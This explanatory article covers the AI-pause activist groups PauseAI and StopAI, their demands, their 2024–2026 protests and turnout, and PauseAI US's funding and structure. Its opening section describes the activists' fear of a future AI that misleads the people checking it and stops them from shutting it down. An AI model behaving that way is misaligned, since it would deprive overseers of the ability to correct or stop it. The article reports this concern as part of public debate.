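# PauseAI and StopAI: the 2024 protests and the choice between legal demonstration and civil disobedience

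## Who were PauseAI and StopAI, and what did they want?

PauseAI and StopAI are activist groups that want governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and it has since grown into a network of national chapters. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded StopAI (also written "Stop AI") in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024, after both had taken part in PauseAI. PauseAI asks for a halt until researchers can show that such systems are safe, and its protesters obey the law. StopAI asks for a permanent ban, and its members have blocked the entrances of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and accepted arrest.

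### The fear of losing control

Both groups worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Engineers train modern AI models on enormous amounts of data instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule, and afterwards they often cannot explain why a model does what it does or predict what it will do in a new situation. In a chatbot this mostly leads to wrong answers, but the consequences could be much worse in a system more capable than its makers. If training had left that system with aims that differ from theirs, it might mislead the people checking it or keep them from shutting it down, and then nobody could correct the mistake. The argument does not depend on machines being conscious. Reichstadter, in UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), spoke of systems that could become powerful enough to control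 the world without being conscious.

Meindertsma's greatest fear, Khatsenkova reported in *Could AI lead us to extinction?* (2023), was that AI would learn to find zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security holes that a program's makers do not yet know about. He thought a superintelligent system could then shut down power grids or weapons if companies and governments had connected AI to them. He also told her there was a real chance that someone would invent such a system within a couple of months, which did not happen.

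### The open letter of March 2023

The demand for a pause was only weeks older than the first of the two groups. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to agree on safety rules strict enough to make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Independent auditors would check compliance.

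The open letter asked for less than its reputation suggests. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that it was not asking for an end to all AI research or the withdrawal of products already on sale. The letter collected 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no laboratory paused.

A second statement followed on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence, given in MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023), ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, mocked it as technology leaders overpromising what their product could do, and other critics told reporters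 that biased and incorrect answers from AI were the bigger problem for now.

### PauseAI

Meindertsma put his job as head of a software company on hold to start PauseAI, which had nearly 300 members by June 2023, according to Khatsenkova. On 23 May, a handful of them protested outside a Microsoft office in Brussels. PauseAI (2023) explained beforehand that they chose Microsoft because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was racing Google and Anthropic to build the most powerful systems. The group believed this race rewarded companies for improving capabilities and neglecting safety. In its press release, it compared AI to an aeroplane that half the engineers thought had a 10% chance of crashing.

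PauseAI's own history, *About Us*, gives Brussels as the movement's first public action, but an older PauseAI list of past protests includes one at Google DeepMind in London on 19 May and one at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. People were evidently protesting in several cities that week, and the founder's own circle remembers Brussels as the start.

The protesters in Brussels asked for a summit. Meindertsma argued that companies would not stop alone because their competitors would overtake them, and that countries had the same problem, so only an agreement among governments could work. The British government hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November, with PauseAI protesting outside, but the governments there did not agree to a pause.

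By the time of StopAI's first blockades the demands had become much more detailed. PauseAI (2024) set them out in a proposal, whose version of 9 October 2024 has three main parts:

- **A pause.** Nobody may train a general AI model more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety can be guaranteed. A model counts as more powerful if it has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), or if training it takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the elementary calculations a computer performs, or FLOPs), or if its makers expect it to exceed GPT-4's abilities.
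- **A treaty.** Every member state of the United Nations would sign it, and governments would enforce it by tracking specialised chips, inspecting data centres, monitoring energy use and rewarding whistleblowers.
- **An international agency.** PauseAI models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would license large training runs, and it would license deployment separately, after independent testers had looked for dangerous capabilities.

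PauseAI suggests that developers need a licence for models with more than a billion parameters, a thousandth of the size at which the pause would apply. The pause would not cover specialised systems, such as those that recognise cancer in medical images. PauseAI also calls on individual governments, particularly California's, to act without waiting for the treaty.

PauseAI would end the pause only if developers knew how to build the systems safely and the systems were under democratic control. It considers superintelligence too powerful for any one company or country to hold, even if it works as intended. The group concedes that developers may never learn to build the systems safely, in which case it would never allow the training.

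PauseAI acknowledges that its scheme depends on governments being able to police large training runs, which need rare and expensive hardware, and that training gets cheaper every year. For when a dangerous model costs only a few thousand dollars to train, PauseAI suggests limiting the publication of more efficient algorithms and perhaps the improvement of chips. Both measures would be far more intrusive than the six-month pause that inspired the movement.

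### StopAI

Kirchner and Reichstadter met through PauseAI, and UnHerd reports that they bonded over the idea of direct action, which PauseAI did not allow. Kirchner had organised protests under the name No AGI before the two founded StopAI. In Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Holly Elmore, who leads the legally separate PauseAI US, says she threw them out over their tactics. StopAI wanted governments to ban AGI permanently.

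Stop AI argues that no experiment could show that an AGI will never come to want something fatal to humanity. Its proposal, which is undated but must be from late 2024 or later because it cites OpenAI's o3 model, concludes that nobody should build one, whatever it might do for medicine or the climate. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), one of the group's organisers wrote that complex systems eventually fail, and that an AGI would consist of hardware that needs temperatures and chemicals lethal to people for its upkeep. The organiser argued that, over a long enough time, the components that best secured those conditions would spread whatever goals the designers had set, and that no control mechanism could hold them back for ever.

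The organiser therefore put the long-term risk of extinction above 99%. This figure depends almost entirely on the premise that control must eventually fail, and the organiser conceded that the press release had leapt from the absence of proof to near-certain death. The organiser also criticised the press release for presenting a 14–30% chance of extinction as the view of experts, because a colleague had combined results from two surveys, one of them small and prone to self-selection. A reader replied that only a fringe minority believes the 99% figure, even among people worried about AI, and that printing it in bold would make the group easy to dismiss.

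PauseAI and StopAI are closer on this point than their names suggest, because PauseAI's pause would also be permanent if StopAI is right that nobody can ever establish safety. PauseAI leaves that question to future research, whereas StopAI wants a new US federal agency whose members must already believe that controlling AGI is impossible.

StopAI's remaining demands go well beyond PauseAI's. It wants governments to destroy existing models at or above GPT-4's level, close the companies or divisions that build them, and ban AI-generated text, images, audio and video entirely. Its first limit on training is the same 10^25 operations that PauseAI uses. It would then lower the limit to 10^12 operations, ten trillion times less, to guard against more efficient algorithms. The group mistakenly compares this limit to the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.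 Watson's rating is a speed, in operations per second, while the limit is a total. A gaming graphics card performs 10^12 operations in well under a second, so the limit as written would outlaw nearly every neural network in use, including those that detect cancer. StopAI would phase such systems out gradually, though it says that even a collapse of infrastructure would be better than extinction.

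A commenter on Transformer's November 2025 article *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* objected that PauseAI opposed AGI, not AI, and that many of its members loved gadgets or worked in AI development.

### Methods

A *legal demonstration* is a public protest whose participants obey the law and police instructions. Before its protest in Brussels in February 2026, for example, PauseAI (2026) told participants that the police had authorised the event. PauseAI also asks protesters to accept a code of conduct that commits them to nonviolence and to respect for everyone present, including police officers.

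*Civil disobedience* is open, nonviolent lawbreaking for a political end, usually by people who accept arrest. Amnesty International's *Civil Disobedience Toolkit* (2024) also includes intentionally breaking a domestic law in its definition, although it is written for human rights campaigns. StopAI's planned protest at OpenAI on 21 October 2024 was a clear example. The organisers announced the time and place, said they expected the police to arrest them, and promised to return after each release until a court kept them in custody.

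In February 2025 Reichstadter and two other StopAI protesters blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and the police arrested all three. StopAI also holds ordinary protests. It hopes to draw 3.5% of the American population, about 12 million people, into peaceful protest, but it also says that a small group could stop AGI by barricading offices and data centres often enough.

| | PauseAI | StopAI |
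|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | A pause on training general models beyond GPT-4, until they are safe and under democratic control | A permanent ban on AGI and the destruction of existing models at GPT-4's level or above |
| **Target** | Governments worldwide, through a summit and a treaty | Governments, starting with the United States, and AI companies directly |
| **Methods accepted** | Legal demonstrations and lobbying | Legal demonstrations and civil disobedience, including blockades, but no violence |

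### Salience, and why 2024 was quieter

Both groups cite polls in which most Americans side with them. In a September 2023 survey by the AI Policy Institute, 63% said regulators should actively prevent superintelligent AI. That figure shows what people answer when asked, but not the issue's *salience*, meaning how much it is on their minds. StopAI's organiser recognised this and expected that most Americans did not yet feel strongly, since clicking an answer in a poll is "low-commitment".

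AI risk drew public attention more easily in 2023, when ChatGPT was still new. GPT-4, the open letter and the extinction statement all came out within eleven weeks, and the Bletchley summit followed in the autumn. The Future of Life Institute's signature counts are a crude measure of how far attention then fell. Its 2023 letter drew 31,810 signatures, but a February 2024 letter that listed AI alongside climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons drew only 2,672. The counts did not recover until the September 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which 134,015 people signed. PauseAI's supporters protested in thirteen countries during this lull, in May 2024, as Gordon reported in *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development* (2024).

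## What happened at PauseAI's 2024 protests, and how many people came?

PauseAI protested at least three times in 2024, in February, May and November, and the crowds were small. Reporters saw dozens of people outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in February. On 13 May, when PauseAI supporters demonstrated in thirteen countries, about a dozen came to OpenAI's headquarters and about 20 to a government department in London. Nobody seems to have published a total for that day, or any count for November.

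PauseAI had protested more often in its first summer. Its list of past protests has ten entries between 19 May and 18 July 2023, six of them in London, and five in the almost seven months after that. In autumn 2023 the group began to concentrate its protests on single days shortly before governments met to discuss AI. It held an international protest on 21 October, eleven days before the Bletchley Park summit, which PauseAI (2023) predicted would be the largest protest for an AI moratorium "by a wide margin". Campaign for AI Safety (2023), another campaign group, reported afterwards that people had protested around the world, but no headcount seems to survive.

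### OpenAI and the Pentagon, 12 February

On 10 January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy without announcing the change. A week later, TIME reported that the company was taking on the Pentagon as a client. PauseAI called a protest at OpenAI's headquarters for Monday 12 February, from 16:30 to 18:00, when employees would be leaving work (PauseAI, 2024). The organisers demanded that OpenAI end its relationship with the Pentagon and take no military clients.

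This demand was unusually narrow for the movement, but the organisers were making a broader argument that nobody could trust a company that revised its ethical and safety limits whenever they became inconvenient. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US made the same case with another example in VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* (2024). She said Altman had bragged in June 2023 that OpenAI's board could fire him, but in November it turned out that the board could not. She concluded that AI companies need outside regulation.

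Another argument in the announcement was weaker. PauseAI quoted Altman as saying that predicting new models' abilities was a "fun guessing game" for his staff, and inferred that even OpenAI does not understand how its models improve. But engineers can know that more data and computing power will make a model better overall without knowing which skills it will gain.

The protesters also urged OpenAI's engineers to quit their work on advanced AI. PauseAI and Sam Kirchner's No AGI hosted the protest together but already disagreed about the goal. Elmore told VentureBeat that she wanted an indefinite global pause on frontier development "until it's safe". Kirchner did not want anyone to build AGI at all. He preferred research into whole brain emulation, which means reproducing a human brain's workings in a computer, and he worried about what he called the psychological threat, that people would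 lose the meaning they get from work if machines did everything. That objection applies even to an otherwise harmless AGI, so safety research could not have resolved it.

The accounts differ slightly on who was in charge. VentureBeat named both groups as organisers, and PauseAI's announcement called Kirchner a co-organiser. In November 2025, PauseAI US said that it had "primarily organized" the 2024 protest and had kept it legal and nonviolent. The statement distanced PauseAI US from StopAI after an alleged threat against OpenAI's staff, described in WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. By then PauseAI US had an obvious interest in stressing its own control, though none of the 2024 accounts contradicts its claim.

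VentureBeat's "dozens" seems to be the only published count. It could mean 25 people or 80, but the lower end is more likely because few people came to other protests in those years. PauseAI had also planned a protest in Britain that afternoon but hadn't settled on a place. PauseAI's own list has only San Francisco for that date, so the British protest either did not happen or was too small to record.

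OpenAI continued its military work. By early 2026 it had replaced Anthropic as the US military's supplier of AI for classified systems, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* (2026).

### The international protest of 13 May

PauseAI held its second international protest on Monday 13 May 2024, eight days before the next AI summit was due to open in Seoul. An early draft of the announcement (PauseAI, 2024) listed only San Francisco and Berlin. The organisers were advertising eight cities beforehand, and supporters protested in thirteen countries, including the United States, Britain, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway.

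The draft took most of its text from the October 2023 announcement, including the word "Saturday", although the date it gave was a Monday. It also made the same requests. It asked policymakers to stop companies from building a superintelligence, with rules that apply before training starts, because a new capability is hard to contain once a model has it. It asked companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle, and it asked the people invited to the summit to put safety ahead of economic growth. In October the organisers had said that average estimates of the probability of human extinction ran from 14% to 40%. The May draft changed the lower figure to 9%.

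In London, "20 or so" protesters stood outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry in charge of AI policy, Gordon reported for TIME. They chanted "stop the race, it's not safe" and hoped policymakers would notice. Anthony Bailey held a sign that compared the human race to Russian roulette.

Extinction was only one of the protesters' reasons for coming. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford undergraduate, said in his speech that AI companies had proved untrustworthy by mistreating workers and by "literally stealing" other people's work to train their models. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, told Gordon that demand for her work had fallen sharply since ChatGPT came out. But she was protesting mainly because future models could do much more harm, and she thought experts' warnings about this were not reaching the public. Bailey accepted that new systems could bring benefits,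 but he worried that the systems people could most easily lose control of would also be the most profitable, so companies would build them unless someone dissuaded them.

The public broadcaster KQED counted "about a dozen" protesters outside OpenAI in San Francisco on Monday morning. Some signs addressed the staff, including one that told them to quit and trust their conscience. Liron Shapira, a spokesperson for PauseAI, told KQED that AI companies were only a few steps from systems more intelligent than humanity, which nobody knows how to control. He hoped that regulators in Seoul would establish that companies have no right to release ever more advanced AI on their own authority.

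Meanwhile, OpenAI was presenting GPT-4o in a livestream. The new model had audio and video abilities, including reading a person's mood from their face, and OpenAI called it a step towards more natural interaction with computers. The company did not respond to KQED's request for comment. The timing seems to have been a coincidence, since the organisers had picked their date to precede the summit. The launch gave reporters a reason to mention the protest but also competed with it for attention.

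PauseAI aimed its message at ministers more than at the company. DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) quotes the group's stated goal of persuading the few ministers going to Seoul to be "the adults in the room". PauseAI believed that only governments acting together could stop the race, and Meindertsma said in a statement to KQED that the 22 people in the room in Seoul were the only ones with the power to stop it. PauseAI wanted them to make an international AI safety agency the summit's main goal.

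KQED noted that far fewer participants were expected at the Seoul summit than had attended the one at Bletchley Park, and the Brazilian government and the software company Mozilla had both opted out. PauseAI feared that the meeting would achieve little. The governments and companies there agreed to far less than a pause.

### Why "thirteen countries" says little about attendance

DailyAI counted fourteen cities and Gordon counted thirteen countries. The figures are consistent, because New York and San Francisco both held protests. But one protester is enough to put a city on such a list, so the number shows how widely PauseAI's volunteers had spread and gives almost no indication of how many people came.

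The two reporters' counts allow a rough upper limit on worldwide turnout. London has consistently had larger PauseAI protests than any other city, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, a 2026 review by the British chapter's lead organiser. If none of the twelve uncounted cities drew more than London's 20, the total was at most about 270. It was probably closer to 90 to 150, which assumes five to ten people in each of those cities. One of them may have had an unusually large turnout, but PauseAI would then have had good reason to publish the number.

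One PauseAI page gives two different lists of locations for the October 2023 protests, so even the number of places is uncertain. One list has seven locations in six countries, including both San Francisco and Boston. The other, in the press release, leaves out Boston and adds Jerusalem and Berlin, for a total of eight locations in eight countries. The organisers may have updated one list and forgotten the other.

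PauseAI's San Francisco protests drew dozens of people in February and about a dozen in May, although the May protest was part of a worldwide event. In February PauseAI had a partner group, a recent grievance that people outside the movement could share, and an early evening slot instead of a Monday morning one. Any of these could explain the difference, but with numbers this small, so could a few friends staying home.

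### November 2024

PauseAI tried the same approach again in the autumn. The US government had invited the world's AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test AI models for dangers, to a first joint meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November (NIST, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce*, 2024). On PauseAI's Discord server, an organiser called the meeting "a unique opportunity" (*2024 November SF AI Safety Summit*, 2024). The organiser was unhappy that France, the host of the next full summit, had renamed it the AI Action Summit and, in the organiser's view, dropped safety from it.

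The post has three proposals: getting China invited, protesting in San Francisco, and writing to the ministers who would attend. China had taken part at Bletchley Park, but the organiser believed it had not been invited since. China's attendance mattered more to PauseAI than to most critics of the meeting, because a pause without China would not solve the competition problem that the group emphasises.

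In London, PauseAI invited supporters to demonstrate at 4:30 pm on 21 November under the slogan "Come back from San Francisco with a treaty", and to go to a pub an hour later. Another protest was planned at the University of Victoria in Canada. Its host, a student named Tristan Trim, wrote in PauseAI's (2024) announcement that he would be there between classes, and that anyone who found nobody there should feel free to hold a sign and talk to people themselves. A count of locations would include Victoria and London equally, whatever the turnout at each.

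There seems to be no headcount for either event. The London one must have had fewer than 50 people, because the British organiser writes that none of the chapter's protests had reached that number by about mid-2025.

### The counts from 2023 to 2026

PauseAI says its protest before the French summit in February 2025 was larger than the one in May 2024. The only detail it gives is that Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo joined, so "larger" may refer to the number of countries rather than the number of people.

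PauseAI first claimed a record crowd in June 2025, when it protested at Google DeepMind's London office because it believed Google had broken its safety commitments. Estimates range from "a few dozen" (Transformer) to about 60. That month PauseAI also held its first training conference, PauseCon, in London, with around 60 volunteers from around the world. Many of the protesters may have been activists in town for the training, so the turnout is a poor guide to how many Londoners would come.

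PauseAI demonstrated in Amsterdam in December 2025 to urge the Dutch government and ASML, a Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, to stop supplying companies that develop superintelligence. It protested at the European Parliament in Brussels on 23 February 2026. The London march followed a few days later and was several times larger than anything PauseAI had organised before.

PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new British group. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, founded it at the end of 2025 to demand legally binding citizens' assemblies on how AI should develop. The march started at OpenAI's office near King's Cross, passed those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, and briefly stopped traffic on a main road. It ended with an assembly where participants discussed their fears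 in small groups.

Transformer estimated that 300 people attended at the peak, and the British organiser also put the march at around 300. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the assembly. These figures could both be right, since people come and go, but only the peak is comparable with the 20 people Gordon saw in 2024.

The organiser calls it the largest protest ever "focused exclusively on the risks of AI", while Transformer calls it the biggest AI protest in Britain so far. "Exclusively" is generous, because many marchers whom Transformer's reporter met had come because of data centres' water use or AI companies' use of artists' work, and one speaker hardly mentioned AI and talked about the power of technology companies. The organiser says the two groups took part in equal numbers, which would make PauseAI's share about 150.

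A month later, on 21 March 2026, nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). The marchers used the name "Stop the AI Race". It wasn't a PauseAI protest, but PauseAI's members took part alongside academics, former employees of AI companies and a group called QuitGPT.

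| Date | Protest | Headcount | Whose count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2023 | International protest, seven or eight locations | None found | |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, during the AI safety summit | None found | |
| 12 February 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco, with No AGI | Dozens | Reporter (VentureBeat) |
| 13 May 2024 | Science ministry, London | About 20 | Reporter (Gordon) |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | About 12 | Reporter (KQED) |
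| 13 May 2024 | Twelve other cities | None found | |
| 21 November 2024 | London | Fewer than 50 | Inferred from an organiser's statement (*One year of PauseAI UK*) |
| February 2025 | International protest before the French summit | None found | |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | A few dozen | Reporter (Transformer) |
| December 2025 | Amsterdam | None found | |
| 23 February 2026 | European Parliament, Brussels | None found | |
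| Late February 2026 | King's Cross, London, with Pull the Plug | About 300 at the peak | Organiser (*One year of PauseAI UK*); Transformer has the same estimate |
| Late February 2026 | The same, including the assembly | 500 over the day | Organiser (Pull the Plug, in Transformer) |
| 21 March 2026 | "Stop the AI Race", San Francisco (not a PauseAI protest) | Nearly 200 | Reporter (Tech Newsday) |

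### Are the protests growing exponentially?

In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British organiser says attendance has doubled "approximately every 7 months", but warns that this is very rough. The published counts give a similar rate. Attendance grew from about 20 people in May 2024 to PauseAI's half of the 300 marchers in February 2026. That is a factor of 7.5 in 21 months, or a doubling time of a little over seven months. Counting all 300 marchers shortens it to between five and six months, but credits PauseAI with people whom another group brought.

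The claim matches the data, but an exponential curve is easy to fit to two or three points, and the starting point here is the turnout on a single Monday in 2024. If 35 people had come to London that day, the doubling time would be about ten months.

The organiser's explanation is that people differ in how much evidence they need before they worry about superhuman AI, and their thresholds form a bell curve. As AI improves, more people pass their threshold, and PauseAI's job is to turn their concern into action. This seems right, but it can't be the main reason for the small crowds of 2024. Surveys in 2023 had already found majorities in favour of strict regulation, so plenty of people had passed some threshold of concern, but only about 20 came to the ministry in London. Most people who agreed with PauseAI did not give up an afternoon to protest.

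Another possible explanation for the turnout in 2026 is that PauseAI found partners. The marches in London and San Francisco that year were both joint efforts, as was its better-attended protest of February 2024. These partnerships create a difficulty for the British chapter, which deliberately concentrates on the risks of human-level and superhuman AI and believes that focusing on its main demand helps keep its goals from being distorted. Many of the people who joined the London march had other concerns. The organiser considers the coalition a great success and hopes that worries about jobs or autonomous weapons will lead people to worry about extinction.

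The chapter next aims for a protest at least twice as large as the February march, or about 600 people. It plans to hold the protest alongside a conference in London, because people sign up for talks more readily than for protests and the organisers can then invite them to both. If attendance doubles every seven months, it would reach 600 around the end of September 2026. The organiser also imagines a million people marching in Westminster, all coming out at once after a serious but survivable AI catastrophe. On the seven-month trend alone, attendance would not reach a million until about the end of 2032.

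## How was PauseAI US set up, and how did it work?

Holly Elmore built PauseAI US almost alone, after leaving the think tank Rethink Priorities, where she had studied the welfare of wild animals. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard, and from 2014 to 2020 she organised there for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways of doing good. Effective altruists had discussed the dangers of AI for years, but Elmore did not work on them until the open letter of March 2023.

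In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview from early 2024, Elmore said that people in AI safety had avoided public campaigning because they assumed voters would not understand the issue and politicians would think them crazy. When polls taken after the letter showed wide support for regulation, she expected her colleagues to start campaigning. Few were interested, so she began to do it herself.

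Elmore's first appeal for money was a GoFundMe page, *Organizing to pause the development of AI*. She proposed letter-writing parties, reminders to call senators and, once she had enough supporters, demonstrations. She said she would work out the right methods as she went along. The appeal raised $7,356 from 33 donors. Elmore later wrote that other donors gave her between about $400 and $10,000 each, which let her leave her job. She also received a grant from a fund called Lightspeed.

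In autumn 2023 Elmore organised two protests in San Francisco. By her count, 25 people came to the first, outside Meta, which was publishing its language models for anyone to use. The second took place in a park as part of the international protest before the Bletchley summit, and reporters were much less interested in it. Elmore thought a protest outside a company's building made the conflict easier to understand than a message to a summit overseas, which was partly why she chose OpenAI for her next protest. She acknowledged that the Meta protest may have drawn more interest simply because it was more novel.

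### Why a separate organisation?

Elmore registered PauseAI US in California on 24 January 2024, according to PauseAI Global's *Legal information*, less than three weeks before the February protest at OpenAI. She had already been organising under PauseAI's name in 2023, so either year can reasonably count as the founding year.

PauseAI US did not split off from an older international organisation, at least legally. PauseAI Global's *Legal Information* dates the Dutch foundation behind the international group to 13 February 2024, and British volunteers had registered a company on 28 December 2023. In *Legal entitiy / entities for PauseAI*, a thread on the movement's Discord, an organiser in the Netherlands had expected to need several entities to make it simpler to hire staff in different countries.

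PauseAI US was a separate organisation mainly because of its lobbying. When a donor asked why the movement did not have one organisation that could spend money wherever it was most needed, PauseAI US answered that it lobbied and had to follow US lobbying law closely.

An American nonprofit can choose to be a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code or an organisation under section 501(c)(4). A 501(c)(3) charity can offer its donors a tax deduction, but lobbying must not be a substantial part of its work. Because "substantial" is vague, a charity may instead opt for a spending limit by making a 501(h) election. A small charity can then spend up to 20% of its budget on lobbying, and up to a quarter of that limit on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press lawmakers about a bill. A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby as much as it likes, but its donors get no deduction.

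Elmore applied for both kinds of status. PauseAI US would be a charity with the fixed limit, and a sister organisation, the PauseAI US Action Fund, would be a 501(c)(4). A Dutch foundation could have paid for some of the same work, but American donors generally cannot deduct gifts to foreign charities.

### Staff, and the relationship with PauseAI Global

By late 2024 PauseAI US had three full-time employees. Elmore was executive director and sole fundraiser. Felix De Simone, a former environmental campaigner, lobbied in Washington and organised volunteers. Lee Green, a consultant who had worked with many nonprofits, had just joined to run operations, which Elmore hoped would free her from administration.

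The two organisations remained linked through Meindertsma, who was secretary of the American group's unpaid five-member board, according to the 2024 tax filing published by Siviq, a website with data on nonprofits.

Elmore described PauseAI Global as ideally an incubator for national organisations. It had the larger online community and the better website, and anyone could join it from anywhere. PauseAI US concentrated on protests, lobbying and groups that met in person. Elmore criticised how Meindertsma ran PauseAI Global. It had no full-time employees, he was running a company at the same time, and volunteers held leading positions. He wanted to pay volunteers stipends, whereas she preferred to hire staff to coordinate unpaid volunteers.

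She admitted she was biased, and she was asking a donor to choose her organisation over his. Her point about staffing is also out of date, since PauseAI Global now lists a chief executive, Maxime Fournes, and directors for organising and communications. But the basic division of work has lasted. According to PauseAI Global's *PauseAI Organization*, national groups set their own strategy and their leaders meet regularly to coordinate.

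### What it did besides protest

PauseAI US planned one protest per quarter for the first half of 2025. Volunteers would also hand out flyers and hold a social event each month. The staff answered reporters' questions about major AI news, and sometimes responded to it by organising small demonstrations or calls to congressional offices.

De Simone met congressional staff and ran online workshops where volunteers wrote to officials or called them. During the hearings on SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, the volunteers contacted state legislators. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. Before the San Francisco meeting of AI safety institutes that November, they emailed attendees to say they hoped for a treaty.

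The group also had more speculative projects. It was working with Gabriel Weil, a law professor, on a ballot initiative that would have made AI developers strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. It also offered to be a plaintiff in lawsuits that friendly lawyers were preparing against AI companies.

PauseAI US's most ambitious plan was the *Gov't Action Kit* (2024), which Louis Berman, a volunteer and software entrepreneur, wanted to send to about 600 federal politicians and state governors. Each recipient would get a signed letter from a local volunteer, two of Berman's books, a booklet of legislative ideas, and a T-shirt and baseball cap. Berman planned to leave out draft legislation so that the kit would count as education rather than lobbying. He put the cost at $50,000, including $10,000 of his own, and proposed another 200 kits for news outlets.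 The group's programme for early 2025 does not mention the kits, so the plan may not have been carried out.

The proposal acknowledges that PauseAI's volunteers had met dozens of politicians in the United States and abroad, but that no government had adopted a law or executive action in line with their demands. Berman blamed the message, which he called a "tough, tough sell". He may be right, but the group was also very young, and in 2024 it had one employee lobbying in Washington.

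### The money

PauseAI US took in $288,319 in 2024, almost all of it donations, and spent $249,095. Pay and related costs came to $206,554 of that.

| Spending in 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Education | $68,453 | 27% |
| Volunteers and community | $55,625 | 22% |
| Lobbying | $21,752 | 9% |
| Management | $64,038 | 26% |
| Fundraising | $39,227 | 16% |
| **Total** | **$249,095** | **100%** |

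Lobbying was the main reason for having a separate organisation, but it was a small part of the budget. Fundraising cost almost twice as much. Lobbying spending was less than half of what the 20% limit would allow. The group combined direct and grassroots lobbying in one figure, so it isn't clear how close it came to the much lower limit on grassroots lobbying, which would have been about $12,000.

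In autumn 2024 PauseAI US told donors it had money only until the end of the year. It expected to need about $295,000 a year and asked for $150,000 to last until mid-2025. Its charitable status was still pending, so it raised the money through Manifund, a funding platform that accepted tax-deductible donations on its behalf for a 5% fee.

The appeal raised $100,000, which Grantable's *Pauseai Us*, a summary of tax filings, also records as a grant. The PauseAI US account lists twelve donations, including one of $90,000. That one seems to have come from Greg Colbourn, who commented that he had given one bitcoin and intended to give a similar amount to PauseAI Global. Without that donation the appeal would have raised $10,000, so the group's finances were less grassroots than its organising. At the end of the year the group had $113,534 in cash but owed its leaders $64,676 in loans.

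PauseAI US closed the appeal once it had its own charitable status. It later cut all ties with Manifund, saying this was because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who had been convicted over the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

The Future of Life Institute, which had published the open letter that inspired Elmore, was another funder. Elmore said it supported both PauseAI US and PauseAI Global, but she didn't say how much it gave. She described her group and the institute as completely independent, and pointed out that PauseAI had always wanted an indefinite pause, not a six-month one.

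In late 2024 Elmore told effective altruists that Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, would not fund PauseAI US "for political reasons". She did not explain this, and Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, does not seem to have given its own account. She may have meant that the funder disliked her politics, but in the same post she wrote that many charitable funders exclude political organisations, which would be a more ordinary reason. Open Philanthropy could also have thought that protests were a poor use of money. Her statement is evidence that she expected no grant, but it doesn't establish the reason.

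### A broad church

PauseAI US tries to recruit people who disagree about what is wrong with AI. In its profile for jobseekers, it calls itself "a coalition of all types of Americans", both AI experts and novices. Artists and writers may object to companies training models on their work, and others may fear for their jobs. They don't need to share Elmore's fear of extinction as long as they want a pause. The group also worked with representatives of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. The union was mainly concerned with digital copies of performers, and PauseAI US wanted to add extinction to its concerns.

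A broad coalition can draw more people, because many more have already lost work to AI, or expect to, than spend their time thinking about superintelligence. A donor on Manifund made this argument, adding that some funders would like the group less for taking this approach. A broad coalition may also be more persuasive. At the London march in 2026, Fournes told the crowd that they had come with different concerns but all wanted AI to slow down, so "maybe it's time to listen", Transformer reported.

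In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, Elmore described her method for holding such a coalition together. Each protest has a "small ask" connected to the news, and the "big ask" is always to pause AI. She planned the February 2024 protest at OpenAI as a general one about a month and a half ahead, then added the demand about the Pentagon when the story broke. In her view, most onlookers will only ever learn the big ask.

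That protest also showed how the method can go wrong. Elmore made an error in the press release, and others repeated it when they described the event. A critic accused her of deceptive practices because she neither cancelled the protest nor changed its theme enough to satisfy him. VentureBeat's headline mentioned military AI before AGI, so at least some readers would have seen the small ask first.

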